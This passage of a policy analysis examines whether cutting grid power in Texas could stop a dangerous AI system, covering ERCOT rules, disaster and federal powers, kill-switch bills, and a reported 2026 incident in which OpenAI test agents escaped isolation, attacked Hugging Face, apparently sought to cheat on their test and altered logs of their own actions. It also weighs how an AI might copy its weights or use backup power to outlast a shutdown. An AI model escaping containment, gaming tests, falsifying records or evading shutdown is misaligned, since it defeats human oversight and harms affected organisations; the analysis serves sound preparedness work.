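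The most promising provision for the hospital attack is another part of §25.200, which lets a transmission utility interrupt service where continuing it "would endanger persons or property." Read literally, this could cover a data center whose computers are attacking hospitals. But the utility must also follow "good utility practice", and utilities normally judge electrical dangers, such as a fallen line, rather than what a customer's software is doing. The rule is also written mainly for "transmission service customers", which in the PUCT's rules generally means companies in the electricity business, while a data center is usually a retail customer.

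Read literally, the rule would also let a utility act on any harm done with a customer's electricity, so it could cut off a newspaper or a bank that it considered dangerous. A court would probably want much clearer wording before accepting that reading. Even if a court did accept it, the rule would only permit the utility to act, so a public official couldn't use it to force a reluctant utility to disconnect a customer.

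A contract could supply the missing authority. Senate Bill 6 bars the PUCT from limiting the extra "electric service requirements" that cooperatives and city-owned utilities impose on large loads. The city-owned utilities in Austin and San Antonio could perhaps require a new data center to agree to be disconnected when a named official declares an AI emergency. The owner's consent would remove many legal objections, but a developer who disliked the term could build somewhere else.

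### The governor's audit

Governor Abbott's audit letter of August 3, 2026, is a recent example of a political order about data centers' access to power. Abbott (2026) gave grid reliability as his main reason and complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of water and power use. He did not invoke a disaster declaration or cite a law that lets a governor direct ERCOT.

ERCOT paused its approvals the same day, and its spokesperson told Texas Standard that it would work with the PUCT "to implement the Governor's directive". The PUCT's chairman also welcomed the letter. Because both bodies agreed at once, nobody tested whether they had to comply.

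The letter did not change ERCOT's rules by itself. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) reports that a week later ERCOT asked for exceptions to several of its own deadlines, including the August 7 deadline for sorting the Batch Zero projects. A governor's letter still has great influence because the governor appoints the commissioners of the PUCT, which oversees ERCOT.

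Lawyers described the directive differently. Gibson Dunn wrote that it "is not a moratorium on data center development", while National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) concluded that it "effectively imposes an immediate pause on approvals". Both can be true, because a developer can keep planning and building a site while waiting for permission to draw power.

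The pause never applied to running data centers. It also leaves out sites under construction that already have approval to connect, sites that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

On September 21, Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to halt permits that data centers were seeking. The agency issues air permits for generators, so such a halt can also delay on-site power. National Law Review reports that TCEQ was issuing permits again by November 16, while the pause on grid connections apparently remained in place.

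Refusing a new connection is legally much easier than cutting an existing one. To refuse, ERCOT only has to withhold approval. A running data center already has an approved connection and a contract for service, and its utility generally has a duty to serve it. Anyone who wants to cut it off needs a legal ground that would survive a challenge by the owner.

A national bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also focuses on new sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes a pause on new data centers until the country has safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. The article describes the bill as unlikely to advance.

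### Disaster powers in Texas

A Texas governor would probably have to declare a disaster to cut off a running site during the hospital attack. Chapter 418 of the Texas Government Code defines a disaster as widespread or severe harm, or an imminent threat of it, from a natural or man-made cause, and lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example. An AI system disabling hospitals in Texas would fit this definition well. If all the hospitals were in other states, the governor would find it harder to show that Texas faced a disaster.

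The declaration gives the governor's executive orders the force of law. It also lets the governor commandeer private property, subject to compensation, and control who may occupy premises in the disaster area. After declaring a disaster in February 2021, Abbott used his emergency authority to order natural gas producers to offer their gas to power plants in Texas before sending it out of state.

Chapter 418 does not specifically mention ordering a utility to disconnect a customer. A governor's lawyers could argue that a governor who may commandeer a data center may also take the smaller step of cutting off its power. The owner's lawyers could reply that the legislature listed the emergency powers it wanted and left this one out. The governor has the better argument if people are dying, but that argument weakens if the danger is only a prediction. Commandeering the site may be more useful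 than disconnecting it, because officials could then order its staff to switch off the generators and the computers.

Texas law has also already given ERCOT a security task beyond managing shortages and voltage. The Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021 bars businesses from signing contracts that would give certain companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access to critical infrastructure. In 2023 the legislature required companies that register with ERCOT to attest that they comply, and let ERCOT suspend a company's registration or its access to ERCOT's systems on reasonable suspicion.

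Whether that law applies depends on who owns or controls a company and what infrastructure the company can access. It does not let ERCOT cut off a data center because of what its computers are doing, and a data center that is only a retail customer may have no ERCOT registration to suspend. But the law shows that the legislature can assign ERCOT this kind of task, and the legislature could pass a similar law for AI emergencies.

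### Federal powers over electricity

The energy secretary has two emergency powers under the Federal Power Act. Both reach the Texas grid, although FERC does not regulate ERCOT's rates.

Section 202(c) applies in wartime, or in an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". The secretary may then order temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The grid attack could cause one of the listed shortages. The hospital attack would have to count as one of the "other causes". Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to those listed, and the peacetime examples here all concern the electricity supply.

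The list of things the secretary may order also omits disconnection. The government could argue that power over the "delivery" of electricity includes stopping it. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy used the section to authorize ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. That order helps show that the section can apply to data centers, including equipment on their side of the meter, but its purpose was to free up grid power while the customers kept operating.

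Lawyers disagree about how broadly §202(c) of the Federal Power Act defines an emergency. In 2025 the Department of Energy began using this power to stop old power plants from retiring, and states and environmental groups sued, arguing that there was no emergency. If the department's broad view prevails, a future secretary will have more room to declare emergencies, but those cases are about whether the grid has enough power.

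Section 215A fits the grid attack better. It covers a "grid security emergency", which includes an actual or imminent "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts the systems the grid relies on and seriously harms its reliability. Once the president identifies the emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order whatever measures are necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. An order lasts up to 15 days unless the president extends it.

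An intrusion run by AI would meet this definition if a person had directed it to cause damage. Whether an AI system acting on its own can commit a "malicious act" is less clear. Such a system might break into a utility's computers while pursuing a harmless task, without anyone wanting to damage the grid. Officials would probably call the intrusion malicious because of its effects, and a court would be reluctant to overrule them during a blackout. But the definition was written in 2015 with human attackers in mind, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

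Section 215A also covers more parties than ERCOT's rules do. The secretary can address orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center connected to the high-voltage network is arguably a user, so the secretary might be able to order it to stop its computers, as well as ordering the utility to open the breakers. This would matter at a site with its own generators, which could keep the computers running after the breakers opened. The section doesn't apply to the hospital attack, because that attack doesn't harm the grid's reliability.

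### Court orders

A judge can order a data center's owner to stop conduct that is causing serious harm. If waiting would cause irreparable damage, the judge can issue the order within hours, before hearing the owner's side. Such an order could be used in the hospital attack because it doesn't require an electrical emergency. The government or an injured hospital would still need a legal claim against the owner and evidence linking the attack to that site.

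A court might also be able to order the utility to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. One reason was that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. A federal judge could perhaps use the same authority to order an electric utility to open a data center's breakers while agents carried out a search warrant. However, cutting off a large business is a much bigger step than what the telephone company had to do, which was easy and cost little.

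### Bills aimed at AI shutdown

Lawmakers have proposed several laws that would make AI systems easier to shut down. They differ most in who makes the decision:

| Proposal | Who decides on a shutdown | Who carries it out | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | The company | The company | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The homeland security secretary | The AI developer | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
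| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The AI developer | The AI developer | Fast-track attempt blocked September 16, 2026 |
| Amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill | A government minister | The data center or AI provider, and the government if necessary | Before the House of Lords in August 2026 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down fully. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the computers a customer was using to train or run a model. That control would have been inside the data center and could have worked regardless of the source of power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it focused on a model's size and cost instead of how risky its use was.

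The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would let the homeland security secretary order developers of the most powerful AI systems to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to be able to carry out such an order.

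According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the triggers include an AI system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal its developer never intended. The secretary could also act if unintended conduct by an AI system had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order has to be proportionate, so the secretary might first tell the developer to limit access or reduce the system's computing power. Officials could check compliance through audits, operating data and inspections.

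An AI system that attacked hospitals on its own would very likely meet one of these triggers, even if the grid were working normally. But the bill covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. As described, the bill could miss an unreleased system that a developer was still testing. Testing is also risky. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*, the sponsors cited an incident in which an OpenAI model reportedly escaped a test environment and gained unauthorized access to the AI company Hugging Face.

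The bill also relies on the developer to carry out the order. One of the triggers is the system sabotaging the developer's shutdown controls, and in that case the secretary would need another way to stop it. Anadolu's account doesn't mention any authority to cut the electricity.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. When Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent in September, Senator Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Neither US bill is known to have passed either chamber.

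The British proposal is the only one of the four that names data centers as something a minister may shut down. It would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which already brings data centers under the country's cybersecurity regulations, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version, and UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists eleven supporters, including two Conservatives. The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. It evidently did not adopt Sobel's clause, since Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a very similar one in the House of Lords.

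His version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would allow regulations that let the minister order the shutdown of a data center or a widely used AI system in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A severe attack on hospital networks in Britain would probably qualify. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon might not, if no network had been compromised.

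The amendment would also require data centers to install equipment that lets them comply with a shutdown order, keep a secure communication channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming operations. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these rules, officials could close the premises or turn the systems off themselves.

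Existing laws let governments restrict access to AI without cutting off its power. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model or withdraw it from the market. Asianet Newsable reports that the US Department of Commerce used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced cyber capabilities. These powers limit who can obtain a model, but the developer might still be able to run it on its own computers.

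### Who pays if the order was wrong?

A mistaken disconnection that stopped a 300 MW data center from computing would cost it $540,000 an hour, or about $13 million a day, at the earlier example's chip rent of $1,800 per megawatt-hour. The disconnection might also damage equipment or leave the data center owing money to its customers.

Under §25.200, ERCOT is not liable for ordinary negligence when it interrupts service to keep the system stable and safe, but it may be liable for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The Texas Supreme Court has since strengthened that protection, ruling 5 to 4 in *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023) that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which blocks most lawsuits for damages. A data center owner could still ask a court to stop ERCOT's officials from exceeding their authority, but this would not recover money already lost.

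A privately owned utility does not have that immunity. Under Section 25.200, the PUCT's standard terms of service for delivering electricity govern its liability. A utility that cut off a data center based on its own reading of "endanger persons or property" would therefore take a legal risk for the public's benefit. Its lawyers would probably want a written order from ERCOT, the governor or a court first, and getting one could take longer than the disconnection itself.

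If the governor commandeered the data center, its owner could claim compensation under Chapter 418. The Texas constitution also requires the state to pay for private property that it takes, damages or destroys for public use, but it is uncertain whether a temporary loss of grid power would count as taking or damaging property. In *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court let people seek compensation after police allegedly burned their house to drive out escaped prisoners, but it also let the city defend itself by proving great public necessity. Stopping an attack on hospitals seems to be such a necessity, though shutting down a data center because of a false alarm might not be.

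The British amendment expressly allows the High Court to cancel the government's requirements and order compensation, but only when officials step in to enforce the rules. An operator would have to challenge the minister's first shutdown order through ordinary judicial review. The Lords version adds a subsection on criminal penalties without updating the later cross-references, so it mistakenly attaches the operator's right to be told about the High Court to the penalties instead of the enforcement powers. Parliament could easily correct this. The minister would also have to report the reasons for a shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

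The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, Asianet Newsable reports. A 300 MW data center would lose $13 million a day by shutting down, which is less than the maximum fine. At the same rent per megawatt, the maximum fine equals the daily revenue from about 460 MW of AI computing. A company running a dangerous system on a 1,000 MW campus could earn about $43 million a day, so paying the maximum fine would cost it less than shutting down.

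## Would grid disconnection work as an AI emergency stop?

Cutting grid power could stop an AI system that runs at one known data center, if its chips have no other power and someone with legal authority learns of the danger in time. It would do little against a system that runs at many sites. Nobody appears to have published a study of using ERCOT's powers for this purpose. The evidence comes from broader proposals for shutting down AI, how data centers get their power, and a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

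### What an emergency stop needs

For an emergency stop to work, someone has to notice the danger in time to act and find out where the AI system's computers are. A person with the legal power to stop them has to give the order, the people who receive it have to act quickly, and the computers have to actually stop. The stop should also do less harm to everyone else than the AI system would have done, and it should be reversible if the alarm was false.

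Grid disconnection would work as an emergency stop only if people noticed the emergency, located the computers, ordered the disconnection and acted on the order quickly, and if the disconnection then stopped the computers. If each of these five steps had an independent 90 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time. Breakers are far more than 90 percent reliable, so improving them would help much less than improving the steps that depend on people.

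How fast the stop has to be depends partly on whether the AI system can copy itself elsewhere. Suppose its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up one terabyte (8,000 gigabits). If it can send data out at 10 gigabits per second, the copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. That is less than half the time ERCOT allows utilities to shed load by remote control. A well-guarded data center would make copying much harder, which is one reason to protect the weights before any emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen this protection.

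Disconnecting a data center without warning causes more disruption. An hour's warning would let staff save work, move other customers' services and cool the equipment down properly, but it would also give the AI system an hour to act.

### Who has proposed cutting the power?

Some of the most direct proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), argues that governments may need to shut down a data center quickly if a rogue AI system is running there or an attacker is using it for a large cyberattack. The paper calls this "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the system has not spread beyond data centers. That seems right for a site whose owner cooperates,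 but it is too optimistic for one with its own turbines and an unwilling owner.

Barnett and colleagues mention the electrical grid only when discussing a harder problem, an AI system that has spread to large numbers of personal computers. They list shutting down parts of the grid as an idea for further research, and say it is unclear whether anyone could stop such a system at all. Blacking out a region is also a much cruder measure than disconnecting one data center campus.

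MIRI often uses "off switch" in a broader sense, which the *Summary* (2026) of its research agenda defines as the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. Barnett and colleagues list tools for this, including tracking AI chips, inspecting data centers and fitting chips with kill switches. They think restrictions inside data centers face no technological hurdles, but that there are not yet even working prototypes of chips that can prove their own location. Grid disconnection could support such a system, but it would not reveal where the chips were.

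*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which, as Barnett and colleagues summarize it, countries would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to prevent any country from building a destabilizing system. One method would be to attack a project's power supply, but that would be a hostile act by a foreign state, so the proposal has little bearing on when a Texas utility should disconnect its own customer.

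RAND, a US policy research institute, has studied more extreme measures against an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system. It finds that none is likely to be reliable. Strongly affecting the whole continental United States with pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, and ordinary building materials might still protect many computers. The pulses might disrupt power lines even where the computers survived, but this would be a very destructive way to cut the power.

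Vermeer leaves out "cutting power to data centers" because it is too local for the emergency he has in mind. He says such local measures are probably still critical to an overall strategy, so his paper is not evidence against using them before a system has spread.

Another RAND project, *Infinite Potential*, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was working out who was behind the attack. A utility can't disconnect the right data center until someone has done that, which would make timing difficult.

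*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that society has to prepare for the second kind by investing in advance in limits on what an AI system can attack. Disconnecting data centers could help only with the first kind, and only while the number of sites is small.

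### The case for using breakers

The best argument for using the breaker is that it is outside the data center's software and usually belongs to a different company. An AI system that controlled the data center's computers might be able to cancel a shutdown command, falsify the records or restart itself. To restore power by closing a breaker in the utility's substation, it would also have to break into the utility's controls, and even then a crew could open the breaker by hand and lock it.

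Much of the equipment is already in place, and Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to prepare to curtail new transmission-voltage customers. Adapting this setup for AI emergencies would mostly mean adding procedures at the utilities. Utilities also maintain their breakers and use them in normal work, so the breakers are less likely to fail than a dedicated AI kill switch that nobody has used for years.

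Disconnection can be useful even when it doesn't stop all the computers at once. In the earlier example of a 200 MW data center, losing grid power stopped 40 percent of the chips and left the rest with about a day's fuel. Officials could use that day to get a court order, send people to the site and turn back fuel trucks. An owner who knows this has a reason to cooperate before the utility cuts the power.

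### Objections

The most serious objection is that most large data centers can keep computing without the grid, so someone would also have to shut off their other power sources. Grid disconnection may become less useful as AI systems become more powerful, because more developers are building their own power plants.

For a cyberattack, such as one on hospitals, cutting the data center's network connections would often be a better first step than cutting its power. It stops the attack whatever is powering the chips, doesn't disturb the grid's frequency, and is unlikely to damage servers. But a large campus has several fiber routes and perhaps private links to the owner's other data centers, and someone would have to cut them all. A system that was designing a weapon could also keep working without a connection. Officials might therefore want to cut the network first and the power second.

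Disconnecting a data center can also cut off unrelated work. If a dangerous AI system uses 30 MW of a 300 MW campus, opening every breaker shuts down the other 270 MW of work, which could include a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Where separate lines feed separate buildings, the utility might be able to disconnect only one building, but it couldn't cut off a single tenant inside it. The owner usually can, which is a good reason to contact the owner first if there is time.

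If grid disconnection were a known emergency stop, an owner determined to keep an AI system running would have a reason to prepare for it, for example by adding generators or keeping a copy of the model elsewhere. A capable AI system might do the same. These preparations take time and usually need people's help, so someone might notice them. But generators are so common at data centers that adding more would not attract attention.

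Officials might also trust grid disconnection too much and allow riskier AI systems to run because they believe they could always cut the power. Disconnecting a site during an ordinary power shortage could reinforce that belief even if the site's computers kept running.

### One campus or many sites

How well disconnection works depends mostly on who controls the site and whether the AI system also runs elsewhere. Suppose a dangerous AI system runs only at a 300 MW campus in Texas. The owner may cooperate, or may refuse or have lost control. In the last column of the table, the system instead runs at many sites in several regions.

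| Requirement | One campus, owner cooperates | One campus, owner refuses or has lost control | Many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | Likely, if the owner monitors the system well | Less likely, because the owner has most of the evidence | Uncertain |
| Known location | Yes | Yes | Only some of the sites |
| Lawful order | Easy, because the owner can agree | Clear only if the grid is in danger | Many authorities, perhaps in several countries |
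| Speed | Minutes | Minutes to open the breakers, but perhaps hours to get an order | Hours to days |
| Computing stops | Yes, if staff also shut off other power | Only if the chips have no other power or someone can shut it off | Only if every site stops |
| Limited harm to others | Fairly good, because staff can protect other work | Poor to moderate, depending on the tenants | Poor |
| Reversible | Yes | Mostly, with some risk of damage | Slowly |
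| Overall | Works, but the grid adds little | Could work, and the grid adds the most | Very unlikely to work |

If the data center's owner cooperated, its staff could stop the AI system in software, check that it had stopped, and cut power to only the affected computers. The utility would mainly be a backup. After the site had reduced its demand, the utility could open its own breakers and lock them open so that nobody could restart the site on grid power by mistake.

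Grid disconnection looks most useful when a data center's owner is willing to shut it down but has lost control of its software. Staff may still be able to walk to the generators and shut them down by hand, and the utility can open its breakers, without relying on the compromised software. If both happen at the same time, the computers stop once their batteries run out.

An owner who refuses to shut down a data center can keep its generators running and its gates locked. The utility could still cut the grid supply if it had a lawful order, but police might have to enter the site to shut off the generators. If on-site gas power could run all the computers, cutting the grid supply might only warn the owner.

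The odds of stopping every copy of an AI system fall quickly as the number of sites grows. If 20 data centers each run a copy, and each copy has an independent 90 percent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all 20 is only 12 percent. Any site still running could copy the system back to the others when their power returned. ERCOT would also have to disconnect a large group of Texas sites in stages to keep the grid stable, which would give the copies at the later sites time to react.

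A single copy of an AI system may use too little electricity to stand out. If it needs 60 AI chips, at 600 chips per megawatt, it would draw 0.1 MW, or the peak demand of about 25 homes. A utility can recognize a 300 MW campus from its meter readings, but it has no way to tell those 60 chips from a small office building. Blacking out the whole area would cut power to homes and clinics, but a copy in a data center with backup generators would keep running.

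### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents that could take actions on computers to complete a task. They were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but many communicated through an unauthorized message board, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two nonprofits that study AI risks, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for ways to cheat on the test.

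This timeline draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led OpenAI staff to one of the tests, but they advised that it didn't need to stop |
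| July 5 | OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the intrusion |
| July 23 | OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the main model and its close relatives |
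| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI had found and shut down one more version |

A grid order could not realistically have prevented the attack, because nobody who could have asked for one knew that it was needed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It had not stopped the agents for good after the earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, its staff had an alert and the means to stop the test, but they did not judge it dangerous enough to stop.

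Hugging Face defended itself without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attackers' last action came on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. But many of the agents' runs had already ended early on July 12, and METR could not find out why, so the attack may have stopped partly by luck.

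OpenAI learned of its role in the attack almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the two companies needed a week to make this connection, a grid operator with no access to their records would hardly have made it sooner.

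An official who had identified OpenAI during the attack would still have needed to know which buildings to disconnect. OpenAI's timeline doesn't name any data centers. The agents acted through virtual computers in the cloud, while the AI models behind them may have been running on chips somewhere else. Cutting power to either site could have stopped the agents, but it could also have cut off other customers. Calling OpenAI would have been faster and more precise.

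A power cut would also have left much of the damage in place. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. If a utility had turned the power off and on again, those accounts would still have been there. Even with the owner's full cooperation, finding the last known version of the model took until July 29.

The incident does give some support for a switch outside the software. By July 19, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of computers that work together. METR also found that agents had altered small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's staff could still stop the tests with their own tools. If agents had used their access to lock the staff out, a utility's breaker could have helped, provided the staff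 knew which site the utility should disconnect and could also shut off that site's backup power.

### What would make the tool fit?

Texas could adapt grid disconnection for AI emergencies, but almost every change that made it more effective would also make it easier to misuse:

| Change | Main cost | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A legal trigger for AI emergencies | Lawsuits, and compensation after false alarms | Officials could use it against a company they dislike |
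| Control over backup and on-site power | New equipment, and a new way for the site to fail | An intruder could shut down healthy computers |
| Verified contacts | Trained staff available day and night | An impostor could order a shutdown |
| A confidential record of where major AI systems run | Frequent reporting by owners | A leak would reveal trade secrets and targets |
| Staged reduction | Lost time | An owner could use the delay to move the system |
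| Drills | Lost computing and staff time | Officials could call a punitive shutdown a drill |

A legal trigger would matter most when an AI system was harming people without harming the grid. It should name the official who can issue a disconnection order, the evidence needed and the sites the order covers. Lawmakers could build on existing US building codes, many of which let a local official have a building's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate danger to life or property, although these codes were written for hazards such as damaged wiring. To limit abuse, a Texas law could require two officials to agree and make the order expire after a set period, such as 48 hours, unless a judge extends it. For a fast-moving attack, the judge's review would have to come after the disconnection.

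Without control over backup power, a disconnection order would still fail at many sites. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost to add a control that keeps the generators from powering the computers. If the utility controlled the grid breakers and a different organization controlled the generator circuits, neither could shut down a fully backed-up site alone. This would protect against mistakes and intruders, but either organization could delay an emergency shutdown.

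Verified contacts are probably the cheapest improvement. Each utility, ERCOT, the state's emergency managers and each large data center could keep a short list of people with the authority to act and a way to verify their identities. Anyone who received an order would call back on a number already on file instead of trusting the incoming call. The list should include someone at the site who can reach the generators, because staff at a company's headquarters may know very little about the site's switchgear.

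Somebody has to be able to match a dangerous AI system to its buildings, though ERCOT doesn't need to know what every computer is doing. Owners could confidentially report where their systems run to a state or federal agency, which would give the utility only an address and a list of breakers. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, already bases some of its power rules on what computers do. Its separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining lets it make miners cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. Checking a claim about AI would be harder, because the same chips can switch from harmless to dangerous work without any change in the power they draw.

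Shutting down in stages would limit harm to other customers and the grid. The owner could first stop the suspect system and isolate it from the network, then shut down the affected building, and ask the utility to disconnect the site only as a last step. Each stage should have a short deadline, and if the owner misses one, the utility should disconnect the site without waiting for the remaining stages. If the system is already copying itself to computers elsewhere, officials should be able to skip the stages, as ERCOT can skip alert levels when grid frequency is collapsing.

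Drills could start with tabletop exercises. ERCOT already holds these for load shedding and could add one in which a data center's owner doesn't answer the phone. A live test could then cut power to one 30 MW computer hall for half an hour, with its generators locked out. At the earlier rent of $1,800 per megawatt-hour, the lost computing would cost $27,000. The test should measure the power reaching the servers and the time from the first warning until they stop.
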